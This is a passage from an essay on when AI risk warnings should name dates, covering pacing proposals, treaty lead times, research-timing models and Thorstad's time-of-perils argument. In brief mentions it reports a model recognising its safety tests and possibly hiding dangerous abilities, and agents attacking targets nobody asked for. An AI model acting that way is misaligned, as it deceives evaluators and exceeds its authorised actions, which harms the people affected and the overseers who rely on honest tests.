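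In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a related scheme, in which a company must halt development if it can't convince outside auditors that its model is safe to deploy. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. He also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

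The signal may be unreliable, and a company may ignore it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. A model that can recognise tests might hide a dangerous ability as well as bad behaviour. She adds that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. An earlier trigger gives a company more time to slow down, but requires it to make sacrifices when the danger looks more remote and rivals are less likely to stop.

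Some measures take longer to put in place than any warning is likely to allow. An international treaty might need ten years of negotiation and inspection before it worked. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for countries to respond. They note that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Anyone who waited for the forecasters to expect this result before preparing for it would have had no time left.

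Toby Ord makes a similar point with a volcano in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. Experts tell a mayor that there is a 20% chance it will erupt next year. She can't carry on as if it won't just because the experts also consider that outcome credible. She would have much less reason to evacuate the town if they had given no probability or period and said only that the volcano would erupt eventually, since many people live safely for generations beside volcanoes that will erupt one day.

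The same is true of a treaty. A long lead time means that governments can't wait for an unmistakable sign, but it doesn't show that they should start in 2026 rather than 2050. To justify starting in 2026, they need some reason to think that arrival around 2036 is likely enough. Yudkowsky and Soares give a rough reason by allowing for arrival within ten years. They don't need to name a year, but this makes their case for acting soon stronger than if they had only said "eventually".

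In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement sets no date for the prohibition to start or end, but a date matters less here than for most expensive measures. The ban would prevent very little until somebody was able to build a superintelligence, and most of the losses it causes would come only then.

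To enforce the ban, governments would have to inspect data centres from the start, and they might block useful research that comes close to what is banned. The ban could also last for ever under the statement's conditions. If scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, people would go without its benefits even if it would have been safe.

### An extra year or two

The value of a delay depends much more on timing. If the inspectors need five years to get ready and a dangerous superintelligence would otherwise arrive in four, a two-year delay averts 200 units of loss. If it would otherwise arrive in twenty years, the inspectors will be ready without the delay.

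Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for a delay of about this length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He also thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI.

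If critical capabilities are two years away, researchers can use the time gained by a slowdown to study systems close to the ones they are worried about. If they are thirty years away, today's systems may turn out to be too different to teach researchers much, and a country that had already accepted one expensive slowdown might refuse another when it would help more. Amodei does give a short horizon for one danger. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

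*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation but still rejects a pause. One principle is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details, which include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

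Lifland estimated how much time this would gain. He generously assumed that the rule would take effect in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. The table gives his median estimates for that rule and for the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has said it will try on its own.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
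|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Even five months is less than half of the extra year that Amodei said would help. The estimates come from a model whose forecasts have changed several times, and Lifland describes their ranges as wide. The proposal would also let a government agency lengthen the waiting period, and it is only one of the five principles.

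Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days as too small a slowdown. He compares it to a driver in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Unlike Westover's driver, this one doesn't know where the edge is, so he can't plan to brake at a set distance from it. If we are in that position, capability triggers won't work either, and Häggström concludes that the driver has to stop.

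Lifland also wants a pause, but mainly because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei's delay of one or two years could be decisive if researchers need two more years with models like today's, but it would help little, whenever it came, if they need twenty. Amodei and his critics therefore need to estimate when researchers will know how to make such AI safe, as well as when dangerous AI will arrive.

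### What to work on first

People who want to reduce the danger have to decide what to do first. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the same hour of work could be worth ten times more or less depending on when somebody did it.

One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that a different danger was more serious, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

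Other kinds of work are better done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out as soon as possible, and a skill learned at twenty can be used for longer than one learned at fifty. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Research with many stages that must be done in order also has to start early. He was least certain about this last effect, and noted that the examples he knew from business involved only a couple of years.

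Ord recommended spending more of the next decade on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific dangers until later. This advice relied on his expectation that most of the danger from AI was at least 25 years away. He based that on a survey in which experts' median year for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Someone who knew only that dangerous AI would eventually come couldn't have decided between recruiting and research.

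In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that not knowing the date is a reason to do more direct research early. If AI arrives in ten years, only people who start now can help make it safe, so their work makes up a larger share of the total than it would if AI arrived in fifty years and many others had time to contribute.

Owen Cotton-Barratt compared a little extra work on the safety of AI that arrives within twenty years with extra work on AI that arrives twenty to seventy years from now. He assumed that each doubling of the total effort on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. A further year of work then helps ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years of work as on one that will receive 1,000. With S for "soon" and L for "later" (no longer the lead time), his comparison is

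value of work on S / value of work on L = (p(S) / p(L)) × (n(S) / n(L)) × (r(L) / r(S)),

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will do on it.

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by their estimates work on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though early arrival was much less likely.

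Cotton-Barratt tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. The amount of work each problem has already received then matters, rather than the time remaining. The median answer was that the late case had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. In this model, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable.

His colleagues' estimates varied widely. With the lowest answer for each ratio in the first model, work on the early case is worth about an eighth as much as work on the late case. With the highest, it is worth about 150 times as much. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the result. He concluded only that both cases deserved separate efforts and that the early one was probably getting too little attention.

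The twenty years end in 2035, and many forecasters now expect AI sooner than his colleagues did. If the early and late cases were equally likely and the other two ratios hadn't changed, the first model would favour early work by 15 to 1. But those ratios have surely changed too, since far more people now work on AI safety.

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that governments and universities should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting the possibility that it arrives late. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the world in three years has no reason to start a book that needs five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so for him the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once decided against writing another book because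 time was too short, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

### If the danger returns every century

The value of preventing a disaster this century depends partly on whether another would follow in the next. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) examines the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than causes such as reducing poverty. People usually support this claim by pointing to the enormous number of future lives at stake, and many of them also think the risk this century is high. Thorstad argues that the claim is hard to reconcile with such a high estimate of risk.

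Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each century brings the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

If people survive this century, they gain v and face the same future again, worth V. Surviving is therefore worth v + V, which equals v/r. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving from 1 − r to 1, an increase of r. The benefit is r × v/r = v, the value of one century.

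Removing this century's risk adds one century to the value of the future, whatever the size of the risk. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to five. If it is 0.1%, the value rises from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is the same because a higher risk gives people more danger to remove now but leaves less future to save.

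One century of human life is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad doesn't deny it. In his model, lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth a tenth of a century's value. But lowering the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth only a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The result is a problem for anyone who thinks that every safeguard on AI will eventually fail. If AI has the same chance of escaping control in every future century, people who prevent it in this century have only postponed it. Protecting everyone now alive is still a good reason to postpone it, but someone who holds this view can't also count millions of years of later civilisation as a benefit.

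Thorstad shows that some obvious repairs don't help much. If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is still worth only half the present century's value. If every century has the same value, making that cut in every century from now on is worth five-ninths of a century's value.

The danger may be high now and fall later, which is the reply that does help. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its technology, and is much safer if it survives that period. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% in each dangerous century and then drops to the level in the first column.

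| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 centuries | 3 centuries |

A warning that the danger will last for a stated period can therefore justify far more effort than a warning that it will last for ever, even if both give the same risk for this century. This holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low, and Thorstad sees little reason to expect both. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology could be more dangerous still. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a large fall in risk. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord puts the total existential risk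 over the next century at one in six and the risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand.

Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety and less on additional consumption. He objects that the model makes consumption the source of the danger, whereas those who worry most about AI and engineered diseases blame technology. It also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

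In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most to the warnings about AI. If people have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a safe one would then protect them, preventing disaster this century could be worth thousands of centuries. A treaty against building superintelligence, by contrast, could collapse in any later century. On Thorstad's model, a ban is worth most if people use the time to find a lasting solution.

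Even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can account for most of the expected value. The top value in the table is 160 centuries. If someone gave that case a probability of 1% and otherwise accepted the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as in the simple model alone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* notes that the value can even become infinite if the later risk is uncertain and might be arbitrarily close to zero. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's argument, warns that such reasoning may give tiny chances of enormous gains too much influence. People who share that worry will want positive evidence that the danger will end, which a warning with no time horizon doesn't provide.

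### The costs of a wrong deadline and of none

In this example, a government loses less by expecting AI too early than by expecting it too late. Starting the inspectors twenty years sooner than necessary costs 20 units, while not having them when AI arrives causes a loss of 200. The early start is therefore worth the money if there is at least a 10% chance that the inspectors would otherwise be late.

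Preparing for AI to arrive soon also puts reputations at risk. Cotton-Barratt observed that if AI had a 1% chance of arriving soon and then didn't, people would probably decide afterwards that the chance had been almost zero. Someone who had spent twenty years preparing for it would look foolish, and few people would be willing to risk that. He also feared that if too many people prepared for early arrival and it didn't happen, it might be harder to get attention for the more likely case of later arrival. He thought it should be possible to guard against this.

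Ord has the same worry about 2027, because so many people took *AI 2027* to be a precise prediction. He suggests that people who warn about AI should be more reluctant to say things that would make them look discredited if it took a long time to arrive. Losing credibility could do more harm than wasting the money. If one missed date halved the chance that a government would later pay for a measure worth 200 units, the expected loss would be up to 100 units, which is as much as inspectors would cost over a century.

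A deadline can also encourage people to relax once it passes. Ana, the imaginary forecaster who began 90% sure of eventual arrival, would still see a 2.8% chance of arrival in the next year after ten years without one. Dismissing the inspectors then would save 1 unit a year but give up protection worth 5.6 units. The seismologists at Parkfield avoided this mistake by keeping their instruments running after the forecast period ended.

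Leaving out the date avoids these embarrassments but makes it hard to set priorities. A minister may hear that dangerous AI, a terrible pandemic and a large asteroid impact will all happen eventually. These warnings could all be true, and the minister still wouldn't know which danger needs money this year. In 2014 Ord thought there might well be more existential risk in the twenty-second century than in the twenty-first, but that would be a poor reason to neglect a smaller risk due in ten years.

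An undated warning also makes it easy to do nothing. Ord expects that many ministers, when they hear that experts are uncertain, will pick whichever credible date suits them. A minister who prefers 2060 can always find an expert who considers it possible, and a warning without a date gives nobody grounds to object.

An undated warning also gives people no occasion to reconsider. If "eventually" justifies the inspectors in 2026, it will justify them just as well in 2126, whether or not they have ever found anything. A government can deal with this by setting a date to review the policy, which doesn't require predicting that dangerous AI will arrive by then. It might pay for the inspectors for five years and publish its estimate of p each year, along with what would raise or lower it. If p stayed well below 0.5%, the government could close the corps in 2031 without claiming that dangerous AI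 would never come.
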